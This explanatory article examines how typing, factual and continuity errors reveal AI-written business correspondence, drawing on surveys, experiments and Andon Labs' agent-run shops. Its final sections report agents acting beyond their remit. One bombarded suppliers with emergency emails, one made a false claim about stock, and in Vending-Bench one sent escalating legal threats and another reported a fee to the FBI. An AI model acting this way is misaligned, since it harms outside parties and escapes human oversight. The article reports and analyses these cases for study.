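# How Errors Reveal AI-Written Business Correspondence

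## What AI-mediated correspondence is

Correspondence between people or organisations is AI-mediated when an AI system has edited, drafted or sent it on someone's behalf. Business examples range from a salesperson's quotation that a chatbot tidied up to an order that a program emailed to a supplier automatically. Nearly all AI-mediated correspondence now uses large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Email is the main channel, but the same tools also write chat messages and replies to web forms.

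The recipient of a business message usually has only the message itself to judge whether a machine wrote it and whether anybody read it before it was sent. Mistakes are one of the few clues, and how much they reveal depends on how the message was produced. A wrong delivery date that a tired clerk typed looks exactly like one that a program filled in and nobody checked.

### The research term, narrowed to business

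Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" in pursuit of some goal. Later papers keep citing this definition. Language models were not yet everyday office tools, and the paper's examples were auto-correct, machine translation and the short replies that Gmail suggests under an incoming email. Even a spelling checker counts, so almost every business email of the past decade would qualify. According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), language models added longer messages that take account of context and adapt as the exchange goes on.

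Hancock and colleagues describe AI-mediated communication along several dimensions, of which two matter most for business mail. *Magnitude* is how much the AI changes, from correcting one misspelt word to writing the whole text. *Autonomy* is how far it can act on messages without the sender's supervision. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) distinguishes magnitude, which depends mainly on what the technology can do, from autonomy, which is a design choice about how much control the user keeps. A firm can, for example, buy a very capable model and not let it send anything.

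Hancock and colleagues describe autonomy using the idea, from economics, of a principal who delegates authority to an agent. Their principal is a human, but in business it is often a company, so here the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a message is sent. The counterpart is the human who receives the message and deals with the principal through it, such as a customer or job applicant.

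Hancock and colleagues' definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which don't represent anyone else, and algorithms that only filter or rank mail. A shop's support bot is a borderline case, but its messages count as business correspondence because it represents the shop, and the customer reads its promise of a refund as the shop's promise.

*IMAGINE* (2022) criticises the definition for covering only how a message is made and ignoring how it is received. This is a fair criticism of the wording, although Hancock and colleagues do mention tools that work for the receiver. It also has some relevance to office email, because Microsoft's assistant Copilot can summarise a thread for a reader who doesn't want to read it. A recipient who relies on such a summary may blame the sender for a mistake that Copilot introduced.

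A cue is any feature of a message that a reader takes as a sign of who or what wrote it. A wrong name in the greeting can be a cue, and so can a long, perfectly punctuated reply that arrives forty seconds after the question. Hancock and colleagues suggested that as AI spread, readers might stop drawing conclusions about people from their wording, knowing that software had helped write it. Or they might keep holding the sender responsible, just as readers in the spell-check era still blamed misspellings on the writer.

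### Three degrees of delegation

Three arrangements cover most business use, and they differ in who sees the words before the counterpart does.

In the lightest form of AI-mediated correspondence, AI polishes a person's text. For example, a purchasing manager types a blunt reply to a late supplier, asks a chatbot to make it more courteous and sends the result. According to United Nations University's summary of the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify, edit or translate the user's own text.

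The purchasing manager wrote her draft ten minutes earlier, so she knows what the message was supposed to say. If the chatbot softened a refusal into a maybe or dropped the deadline, she could catch the change by comparing the two versions. A wrong price in her own draft is harder to catch because she already believes it. The chatbot will probably leave it unchanged, and the counterpart will then receive her error in a message the chatbot reworded.

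In the next arrangement, drafting for approval, AI writes the message and a human reads it before it is sent. In interviews for *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of generative AI in workplaces, one participant describes simply asking for "an email written to the executives". Another always adjusts the draft to suit their own style.

Here the reviewer reads a draft she did not write, about facts she may not know. She can catch a wrong name in the greeting or an unfilled blank in square brackets just by reading, but to catch an invented order number with the right number of digits, she has to check the order system. If she sees one draft at a time, she can also miss that it contradicts an earlier message unless she scrolls back up the thread. Reviewers may not make these checks, since a worker with sixty drafts to clear in a morning has good reason to skim. Nobody seems to have published a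 measurement of which errors they catch.

In the third arrangement, an AI agent sends the message alone. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions without a person approving each one. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent named Luna. Blooloop reported that the company gave Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, email and internet access, and that Luna advertised jobs, held phone interviews and chose whom to hire. The shop's page, Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, is written in the first person as Luna. It lists email among the tools Luna controls and vendors who stop replying among Luna's problems.

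With an agent like this, no person checks an email before the agent sends it. Software can block some errors, for instance by stopping any order above a set sum. Someone who reads the log the next morning can find the errors an approver would have caught, as well as those visible only across several messages, such as a duplicate order. By then the recipient already has the email and may well be the first person to read it.

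Researchers do not always distinguish between these arrangements. In a trust experiment reported in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022) told some readers that the sender had written an email with a smart auto-complete system, and others that an advanced AI system had written it on the sender's behalf. The second description does not specify whether the sender read the email before it was sent, which is the main thing someone needs to know to interpret an error.

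### How an agent answers an email

Suppose a bakery writes to a café: your Thursday order says 40 loaves, last week it was 14, please confirm. The café's agent consists of a language model plus ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out its requests. An answer comes about roughly like this:

1. The software detects the new email and gathers text for the model: the thread so far, the café's standing instructions, any stored notes, and a description of the tools the model may call on. It may also fetch records such as the order sheet. The Decoder, reporting on the AI company Anthropic's advice to developers, gives much the same list of ingredients.
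2. All of this goes into the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time.
3. The model generates a reply piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the contents of the window and the reply so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats.
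4. The output includes a request to use the email tool, with the recipient, subject and body in a fixed format. The software passes the request to the mail service through an API, an interface that lets one program operate another. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes email agents in these terms, as model reasoning joined to external email APIs.
5. The mail service returns a confirmation, which goes into the window too. The agent then carries on with the next action, perhaps correcting the order, or stops.

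The generating step explains a good deal about the mistakes. If C stands for everything in the window and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(t₁ | C) × P(t₂ | C, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | C, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Every factor depends on C, which holds only what the software loaded or the tools returned. Beyond that, the model has only its general training, which contains nothing about this café's bread. If the order sheet is in C, the correct number of loaves is by far the most likely continuation. Without the sheet, the model still assigns probabilities to numbers and writes a fluent confirmation with a number in it. An agent can look up the order, but only by making a separate tool call.

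Sending the email, by contrast, is technically simple. The software can save the text under Drafts for a person to approve, or it can call the send function and send the email without approval. A single setting can determine which happens, and the bakery would receive the same email either way.

When the session ends, the context window empties. Sending an email does not change the model, so when the bakery writes again next week, the agent may have only its notes from the earlier exchange, unless the software also searches the mailbox. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* describes one way to keep such notes, a memory tool that lets the company's Claude models store information outside the context window and consult it in later sessions. A useful note for the café would be "bakery, standing order, 14 loaves". If no earlier session saved that note, nothing the agent loads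 will mention the agreement that the bakery's clerk remembers.

When a long session fills the context window, the software has to delete old material or condense it into a summary. Even before the window is full, a model recalls information from it less accurately as the number of tokens grows, a finding that a developer guide from Anthropic calls "context rot". So a reply may omit a price from the first email of a long thread because the price is no longer in the window, or because the model failed to recall it.

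Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm. According to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, the company's Lukas Petersson said the agent's ordering mistakes were probably due to a "limited context window". A supplier cannot tell whether such a mistake came from a deleted message, a missing note or poor recall.

### How much workplace correspondence AI helps write

There are counts of the people who use AI at work and of the tasks they give it, but no good count of the emails it helps write.

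The best count of people who use AI at work comes from Gallup, which surveys random samples of US employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 16% of employees used AI daily in their role, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Writing is the most common use. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that in the second quarter, 51% of employees who used AI at work used it for writing and editing. Since 52% of employees used AI that quarter, about 27% of all employees used it to write or edit. That figure includes reports and slide text as well as email.

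Usage logs record work more directly because they do not depend on anyone's memory, but the companies selling the tools own the logs and employ most of the people who analyse them. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million requests to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, from 973 customers six months after each had adopted it. Drafting messages accounted for a large share of the requests, as did documentation and technical help, and communication was among the most common tasks in every major industry group. In a larger sample, early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more requests a week than the average active user at the same firm. If that holds for email, the heaviest users are often the people with the least experience to help them check a draft.

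Microsoft's logs show a similar pattern. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 175,274 prompts to the company's M365 Copilot Chat from one week in February 2026 and found that almost a quarter were requests for text editing. Requests to refine content made up 32% of prompts from customer support staff, against 17% from software and IT staff. Yet when they sorted conversations by work activity, responding to customers' problems and inquiries made up only 0.7% of what users were trying to do. That figure may be low because an email to a customer that someone pastes in for polishing may count as editing. The data also exclude AI use inside Outlook, where a lot of email help presumably happens, so they probably understate how much people use AI for email.

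Experiments, unlike the logs, can compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Immorlica, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial, run between September 2023 and October 2024, that gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms one built into their email, documents and meetings. Estimates of the time saved vary. *Need or Reputation?* cites a saving of about two hours a week on email tasks from a 66-firm experiment. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), also from Microsoft, reports that regular users spent half an hour less a week *reading* email, and that they replied to as many conversations as their colleagues but somewhat faster. Neither figure shows how much of the replies the AI wrote, and the tools of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than today's. Estimates from detection software don't show this either, because researchers run it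 on published documents and business email is mostly private.

There is even less evidence about email that agents send on their own. *Need or Reputation?* names OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, and Gemini in Gmail as tools that people already use to draft and revise sensitive business messages, but gives no message volumes. In Kemp's figures, 16% of workplace AI users reported using AI for automation of any kind. That figure covers employees who automate parts of their own jobs, so it would not include a support agent that a company runs centrally to answer thousands of customers a day.

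## When an error points to a machine

An error in an email is evidence that AI wrote the email only if AI makes that error more often than people do. If people make it more often, the error is evidence of a human writer, however bad it looks. If both make it equally often, it isn't evidence either way.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable a cue is if an AI wrote the message than if a human did:

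likelihood ratio = P(cue | AI) ÷ P(cue | human)

P(cue | AI) is the share of AI-written messages that contain the cue, and P(cue | human) is the share of human-written messages that do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of a firm's AI-written emails and 2% of its clerks' emails greet the customer by the wrong name. The ratio P(cue | AI) / P(cue | human) is then 3. A ratio above 1 is evidence that AI wrote the message, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that a person did.

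To calculate the probability that AI wrote the message, the recipient needs both the ratio and a prior, which is the probability she would have given before she noticed the cue. Bayes' rule combines the two and is simplest in odds, the probability of AI divided by the probability of a human. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

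The prior probability that a business email is AI-written is partly a guess, because nobody has a good count of such emails. Estimates for other kinds of document give a rough idea. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. Those figures are two years old, and what the recipient knows about the sender probably matters more. The prior should be much higher for an email from a support address that answers in seconds at 3 a.m. than for one from a plumber who has always replied from his phone.

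### The ordinary typo

People misspell words because their fingers slip or because they don't know the spelling. A language model doesn't type, and most of the text it learned from is spelt correctly, so it rarely produces a misspelling. The ratio for an ordinary typo should therefore be below 1.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms, four to a room. After three minutes of conversation, everyone had to say which of the others were human. The researchers also ran a spelling checker over the messages, after expanding common abbreviations and excluding slang. Human messages were about twice as likely as AI messages to contain a spelling error, which gives an error a rough likelihood ratio of 0.5 for AI over human authorship.

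The comparison is crude. The humans' messages averaged 5.3 words and the agents' were more than three times as long, so the agents had more chances to make a mistake. Per word, the gap must be roughly sixfold. But one of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, misspelt words almost as often as the humans did. All four were small models that anyone can download, and people write differently to a supplier than in a three-minute group chat. The 0.5 is good enough for a rough calculation, but it was not measured on office email.

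If a recipient thinks a message is equally likely to be from AI or a human, seeing a typo halves the odds of AI from 1:1 to 1:2, so the probability falls from 50% to 33%. If she starts at 10% and finds a different cue that is ten times as common in AI-written messages, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. The table also shows the other two combinations of starting probability and cue. Both starting probabilities and the ratio of 10 are assumptions.

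| Probability of AI before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 (typo) | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.5 (typo) | 1 to 18 | 5% |
| 50% | 10 (other cue) | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 10% | 10 (other cue) | 10 to 9 | 53% |

Even with a ratio of 10, nearly half of a recipient's accusations would be wrong if she started with a 10% probability that a message was AI-written and accused every sender whose message contained that cue.

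If a typo makes AI less likely, the absence of typos must make it more likely, but usually not by much. If 40% of human messages and 20% of AI messages contain a typo (figures assumed to match the ratio of 0.5), then 60% of human messages and 80% of AI messages have none, and the ratio for a clean message is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. That raises a recipient's estimate that AI wrote the message from 50% to only 57%.

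The presence and absence of the same kind of error cannot both be signs of AI, but people cite both. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 74 surveys from school and university students in Vermont. Some students said that AI writing has "foolish and simple mistakes", and others said that it has no spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers did not test who was right. Some of these students may have been thinking of different errors, since a text can have perfect spelling and a wrong date. But that doesn't explain why one student described AI's grammar as both extremely formal and full of errors.

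The human error rate changes over time too. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) reports that typos and spelling errors in peer reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, fell from 7.79 per 1,000 words in 2017 to 5.54 in 2024. The share of reviews with no errors rose from 31.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024. The paper calls this "very soft evidence" that reviewers were using AI, and mentions spell-checking tools as another possible cause. The decline began years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI can't be the whole explanation. If better spelling software is making human writers more accurate, a clean email is even weaker evidence of AI than the calculation above suggests.

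### Several errors with one cause

A recipient who finds three errors in a message can multiply their ratios together only if the errors are independent among messages by AI and also among messages by humans. Within each group, finding one of the errors must not change the chance of finding the others.

Errors in business email often break this condition. Suppose the café's agent has a note on its bakery that reads "contact Marta, 40 loaves, Thursdays", and all of it is out of date. The agent writes to Marta, who left in the spring, and orders 40 loaves for Thursday when the agreement is now 14 on Tuesday. If each error on its own has a ratio of 4, multiplying them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise a recipient's estimate that a machine wrote the email from 10% to 88%.

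But only one thing went wrong, which is that the agent used a stale note. The correct calculation takes account of the errors already seen:

combined ratio = LR(name) × LR(quantity, given the wrong name) × LR(day, given the wrong name and quantity)

A clerk working from an old index card would also have got all three wrong. If the wrong name came from an old record, the wrong quantity and the wrong day were almost certain to follow, whether a person or a machine wrote the email. The ratios for those two errors are then close to 1, and the combined ratio stays at about 4. The recipient should then raise their estimate from 10% to about 31%.

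*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people's mistakes tend to cluster by topic. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, whereas a language model's mistakes are scattered across unrelated topics. On that view, a wrong name, a miscalculated discount and a mix-up about the customer's country would together be stronger evidence of a machine than three wrong details copied from one old note. The recipient can't see the sender's notes, so she can only ask whether one outdated record would explain all the errors.

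### What readers make of a typo

Before AI could write a decent email, a typo mostly made the writer look bad. In *I think your going to like me*, Queen and Boland (2015) had 30 students at the University of Michigan read emails answering an advertisement for a housemate. Each typo worsened the overall rating by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Grammatical slips such as "your" for "you're" also made the writer seem less appealing as a person, but typos did not.

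Some readers now see typos more kindly. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the same university, found in earlier research on online dating that people took a typo to mean the writer was uneducated or didn't care. She now thinks "a typo maybe signals that you actually do care", because you wrote the message yourself (Hindi, 2026, *Does a typo prove you're human?*). In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a study of scam text messages, participants often took typos and awkward phrasing as signs of a human writer, but their guesses about who wrote the messages were no better than chance.

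The best experiments on this come from customer service chat. Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, tested what happens when an agent makes a typo and corrects it, for example by writing "helo" and then "*help". In most of the experiments, participants answered four questions about how human the agent seemed, including whether it would get a joke and whether it ever got tired at work. The researchers averaged the four answers into a score from 1 to 7.

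| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Score with no typo | Score with a corrected typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 385 | Live chat with a scripted chatbot | 3.27 | 3.99 |
| 1B | 200 | Live chat with a human research assistant | 3.58 | 4.31 |
| 1C | 301 | Screenshot of a service agent's greeting | 2.73 | 5.15 |
| 2 | 518 | Live chat with a scripted chatbot | 3.45 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 386 | Greeting that appeared line by line | 3.15 | 4.49 |

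In a further group in Experiment 2, the agent made the same typos but left them uncorrected. It scored 3.50, practically the same as the agent with no typos. Many people in this group seem to have missed the mistakes, since 66 of 173 failed a question about which typo the agent had made, but leaving out everyone who failed did not change the result. So it was the correction that made the agent seem human. Bluvstein and colleagues think this is because a correction suggests that the writer is paying attention and cares how they come across.

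The effect was much larger in the screenshot experiment than in the live chats. Participants in the screenshot experiment saw only a short greeting, so the correction was a large part of the evidence they had. In experiment 3, participants who were told that the agent was a chatbot still rated it as more human when it corrected itself (3.25 against 2.53). The difference was larger among participants who did not know what the agent was (4.97 against 3.14).

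These scores measure what readers believe, which can be quite different from the true likelihood ratio. In experiments 1A and 2, every agent was a chatbot, and the one that corrected its typos was following a script, so a reader who took the correction as evidence of a human would have been wrong.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to email. A chat partner can fix "helo" a second later, but hardly anyone sends a second email to correct a typo. If email readers react as the chat participants did, uncorrected typos will do little to make the sender seem human, even though they are evidence of a human writer. Bluvstein and colleagues tested only harmless slips and leave open whether correcting wrong information would have the same effect.

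### Typos on purpose

A typo is useful evidence of human writing only while AI-written messages contain fewer typos than human ones. Once senders know that readers look for typos, they can add some. Programmers were doing this long before ChatGPT. Bluvstein and colleagues mention that some entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that try to pass as human, deliberately added typos. They had some reason to, since a review of such contests quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes a judge who correctly picked out the human because of "a lot of spelling mistakes". More recently, the makers of the online game *Human or Not?* gave their bots slang and intentional imperfections, as Di Maio and colleagues describe.

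Office workers can now use Sinceerly, a browser extension that uses AI to make polished emails rougher, including by adding mistakes. The user can choose how rough. Ben Horwitz, a Harvard student who also invests in start-ups, built it with Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Horwitz says in *Meet Sinceerly* (Gupta, 2026) that he was sick of the "AI slop" in his inbox, that the project began as a joke and a comment on office communication, and that he doesn't expect it to become a major business.

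Horwitz tested Sinceerly by emailing the chief executives of five large companies he had no connection with. Tangermann reports in *New Browser Plugin Adds Typos to Your AI-Generated Emails* that four replied, two of them with typos. Horwitz reported no comparison with emails without typos, so we can't tell whether the typos helped. When Tangermann's publication, Futurism, tried the extension, an error message made it largely useless.

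A small calculation shows how fast such a tool could spoil the cue if many people used it. Keep the assumed rates from before, with typos in 40% of human messages and 20% of AI messages. Now suppose that a quarter of AI-written messages go through a program that always adds a typo. The rate for AI becomes

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 100% = 40%

The ratio is now exactly 1, so a typo no longer helps the recipient identify the writer. If more than a quarter go through the program, a typo becomes evidence that AI wrote the message.

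Human writers who add typos to their own work have the opposite effect. According to The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift*, some job applicants put typos in their cover letters to prove that no AI wrote them. If they did write the letters themselves, they make typos more common in human writing, and so a typo becomes slightly better evidence of a human. There seem to be no figures on how many people add typos to AI text or to their own. Publicity may matter more than use, because a recruiter who has read about Sinceerly can start to distrust typos even if none of her applicants has installed it.

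Senders have less reason to fake other errors, such as a wrong price, which can cost them money, whereas a misspelt word is only slightly embarrassing. A wrong price that an AI has put in is also hard to hide, because someone has to find it first, and that takes the checking that using AI was supposed to save.

### Errors of typing, fact and continuity

Errors in business messages fall roughly into three groups. Typing errors are slips in spelling, grammar or punctuation. Factual errors get something about the world wrong, such as a name, price or date. Continuity errors contradict something the same sender wrote earlier. A sender who agrees to 14 loaves on Monday and confirms 40 on Wednesday has made a continuity error, even if each email looks sensible by itself.

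Errors of typing are poor candidates for revealing AI, because they normally favour a human writer and anyone can add them.

Errors of fact are harder to judge because people make so many of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 57 concerned the name of a person, place, organisation or similar, 29 a wrong figure and 24 a wrong date. Professional editors missed these errors, so an ordinary sales office presumably does worse.

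The kind of factual error may be more informative. Iwamoto and colleagues compared the 234 newspaper corrections with 620 wrong answers from two collections of AI errors. In 49 of the corrections, the writer had chosen a wrong character with the same sound, changed the number of digits (two tons for 20,000 tons) or used the wrong unit or period (a barrel for a gallon). Only one of the AI errors was any of these kinds. The AI systems tended to replace one thing with another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another, or one number with another of the same length.

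So a quotation for £1,400 instead of £14,000 looks more like a human slip, while one for £14,350 instead of £12,900 could come from a person or an AI. But these counts don't give a likelihood ratio for email. The AI errors were answers to quiz-like questions, and researchers deliberately induced the ones in the larger collection. The counts also show only what kinds of error each group makes, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often an error turns up per message.

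How confidently a message states a wrong fact might also be a clue. Schneier and Sanders point out that people often admit when they don't know something, while a language model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. A clerk who is unsure about the bread order might write "I think it's 14, let me check", but she would sound as confident as a model if she had copied the number from the wrong row. Their essay dates from January 2025 and contains no counts, and models have improved a great deal since. A confident wrong fact is probably slight evidence of AI, especially when the sender's staff would be expected to know the answer.

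Errors of continuity are the most likely to point to a machine. An AI agent may contradict a price it agreed to yesterday because that email is missing from its context window, while a clerk will usually remember agreeing to it.

Some older evidence suggests that continuity is a weak point for machines. *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) found that GPT-4 passed as human 51.9% of the time after three turns of dialogue, but only 38.9% after ten. It attributes the drop to the difficulty of staying consistent over a long conversation. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and the pass rate reflects everything the judges noticed, not just contradictions. Newer agents have larger context windows and better ways of keeping notes, so the gap between them and a forgetful clerk has probably narrowed.

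A sender who seems to have forgotten an earlier message may still be human. Three people may share the address orders@ and sign with the same name, and the one on duty on Wednesday may not have read Monday's thread. The error is therefore stronger evidence of a machine when the recipient knows that she is supposed to be dealing with one person. Forgetting a job offer overnight is also stronger evidence than forgetting an attachment, because people rarely forget that they have offered someone a job.

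The recipient can check errors of continuity herself. She can show that the seller has contradicted himself by rereading his earlier messages, whereas she would need access to his records to show that a stock figure is wrong. The contradiction is even easier to see when the sender repeatedly points it out, as some AI agents have done by sending one correction after another.

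## Repeated corrections and self-reversals

A correction cascade is a run of messages in which the sender repeatedly retracts, amends or reverses their own earlier statements. This is not an established technical term. It describes what the recipient sees, whatever the cause. "Repeatedly" here means at least two corrections on the same matter, since almost everyone sends one occasionally.

In a correction cascade, a sender repeatedly corrects or reverses their own messages. For example, the café might send the bakery four emails in one morning. It orders 40 loaves, then apologises and asks for 14, then asks the bakery to ignore that email because 40 was right, and finally begs it to bake nothing until further notice. A few more ordinary things can look like a correction cascade.

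A clerk who writes "sorry, I meant Tuesday" fixes one mistake, much like the chat agents that corrected their typos, and doesn't return to it. Faulty mail software can send the same message twice, but the copies are identical. When an AI agent resends an email, it usually generates the text again, so the wording changes.

Renegotiation is harder to separate from a cascade. A sender who renegotiates changes what it wants without denying what it wrote before. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an example from a simulated business that an AI agent ran. The agent wrote to a supplier that "given the current financial constraints" it would like to modify its order to 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each. In practice, when a firm changes its order three times in a day, the supplier may never learn whether the firm was renegotiating or had lost track of its order.

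### Mona's emergency emails

The best-known case comes from the Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. The agent in charge, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini, according to AP (2026), and handles almost everything except making and serving the coffee.

In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this from Andon Labs' own account, which also describes how Mona often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo or amend an order after such mistakes.

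That sentence is most of the evidence. "Often" suggests a habit, but there is no count, and we don't know whether Mona's later emails to a supplier contradicted the first or just repeated it. Repeatedly changing the quantity would be a correction cascade, while resending the same cancellation would be a single correction. Happy Mag writes that Mona "spammed" suppliers while trying to reverse incorrect orders, which fits either reading.

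Willison thinks the experiment is unethical because it takes up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants a human operator to stay involved whenever an agent does something that affects outsiders. Andon Labs calls the café a controlled environment for finding failures before agents operate without oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But Willison seems right, because the suppliers are outside Andon Labs' control and a real person has to work out which emails to obey.

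### Luna and the tea

In April 2026 Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, told NBC News by phone about tea that the shop did not sell at the time. It retracted the statement by email within minutes. RetailWire lists the tea among several blunders that NBC reported, along with an attempt to hire a painter from Afghanistan.

A single retraction is a striking error even though it isn't a cascade, because the owner of a small shop who chose all the stock herself would hardly ever get this wrong. She would know whether she sold tea, even if she was too tired to remember its price.

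The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) describes Luna as "lying about its actions". That wording is too strong if it implies an intention to deceive. If the stock list was missing from Luna's context window, tea was a likely guess for what a small boutique sells.

Luna also used different models for voice and reasoning. The Rundown's *What happens when AI runs a retail store* names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reasoning and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a smaller and faster model, for voice. Speed matters on the phone because callers won't wait half a minute for each answer. Claude probably wrote the email, though nobody has confirmed this. If it did, the reporter heard the claim from Google's model and got the retraction from Anthropic's, and the apparent change of mind was one system checking another's output.

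A few weeks later Luna told a reporter from Sherwood News that the shop stocked tea and that margins on tea and chocolate were often 30% to 40%. The reporter had visited the shop and did not object, so the shop may have started selling tea by then.

### Lost and stale context

Happy Mag reports that Andon Labs attributes Mona's repeat orders to earlier orders dropping out of the context window as logs pile up. It is a small step to infer how this could lead to a cascade of corrections. A second delivery arrives, the baristas complain, and Mona writes to cancel. If the first order is still missing from the window, the cancellation may well refer to the wrong order, and Mona then has to send another email to correct it.

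An AI can also fail to load information that it has stored. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff but did not apply it to an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Months after writing the policy, Luna retrieved it at Andon Labs' prompting and only then recommended "parting ways" with the employee, according to Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026). To the employee, Luna must have seemed to tolerate lateness for weeks and then abruptly stop.

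*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how models perform when they receive information gradually. The researchers split 600 tasks that a model would normally get as one complete instruction into pieces. An arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs became five short messages, with the question in the first and the rate of melting in the last. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

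Scores averaged 39% lower than when models got the full instruction at the start. Models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting the instruction did not by itself cause the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and setting, and split the drop into two parts:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

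Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When the information came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same task differed by about 50 points. The models could still do the tasks, but whether they succeeded on a given run was largely luck. If this carries over to business email, a customer who spreads an order over five messages might get a correct confirmation one week and a badly wrong one the next.

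In the paper's analysis, the models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. They also paid too much attention to the first and last turns and lost what came between. In a five-email order, they would be likely to miss a change of delivery address in the third email.

This explains the error that starts a cascade better than the cascade itself. A model that keeps its first answer will repeat it, and Laban and colleagues found that models did not recover after going wrong. A model reverses itself only if something prompts it to drop the error, such as a barista mentioning that there is no stove. The study also used tasks such as code, database queries and arithmetic, and none of its simulated users was a supplier.

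The models are also old now. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that performance does drop, but because models misread what users mean rather than because they lack ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that even frontier models still had the problem. Their training method brought small models back to 92–100% of their single-message scores, so the problem may not last much longer.

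There is also evidence from Andon Labs against blaming the context window. Lukas Petersson, who said that a limited context window probably caused Mona's ordering mistakes, co-wrote the Vending-Bench paper with Backlund. In that simulation, agents with a memory of 30,000 tokens ran a vending machine, ordering stock by email and paying a fee of $2 a day. In nearly every case, sales eventually stopped. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the memory filled up, for nine models, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. When they varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the versions with more memory did worse.

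Both of Petersson's explanations could be right. The paper measured when a business collapsed, and an agent can lose track of one napkin order without its business collapsing. Still, a bigger context window may not be enough to stop the emergency emails.

### Actions that nobody checked

Most of the collapses in Vending-Bench began with the same small mistake. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day, and it tried and failed to stock the machine. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem, but the agent responded to an imaginary crisis instead.

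In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day. The first emails gave 30 days' notice of legal action, but the notice period eventually shrank to one second. By then the products had long since arrived, and the agent was demanding $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was the refund and nearly all the rest was compensation for "total business destruction".

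In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer on average, declared the business closed after a similar mix-up. When the $2 daily fee continued, it sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". It later reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

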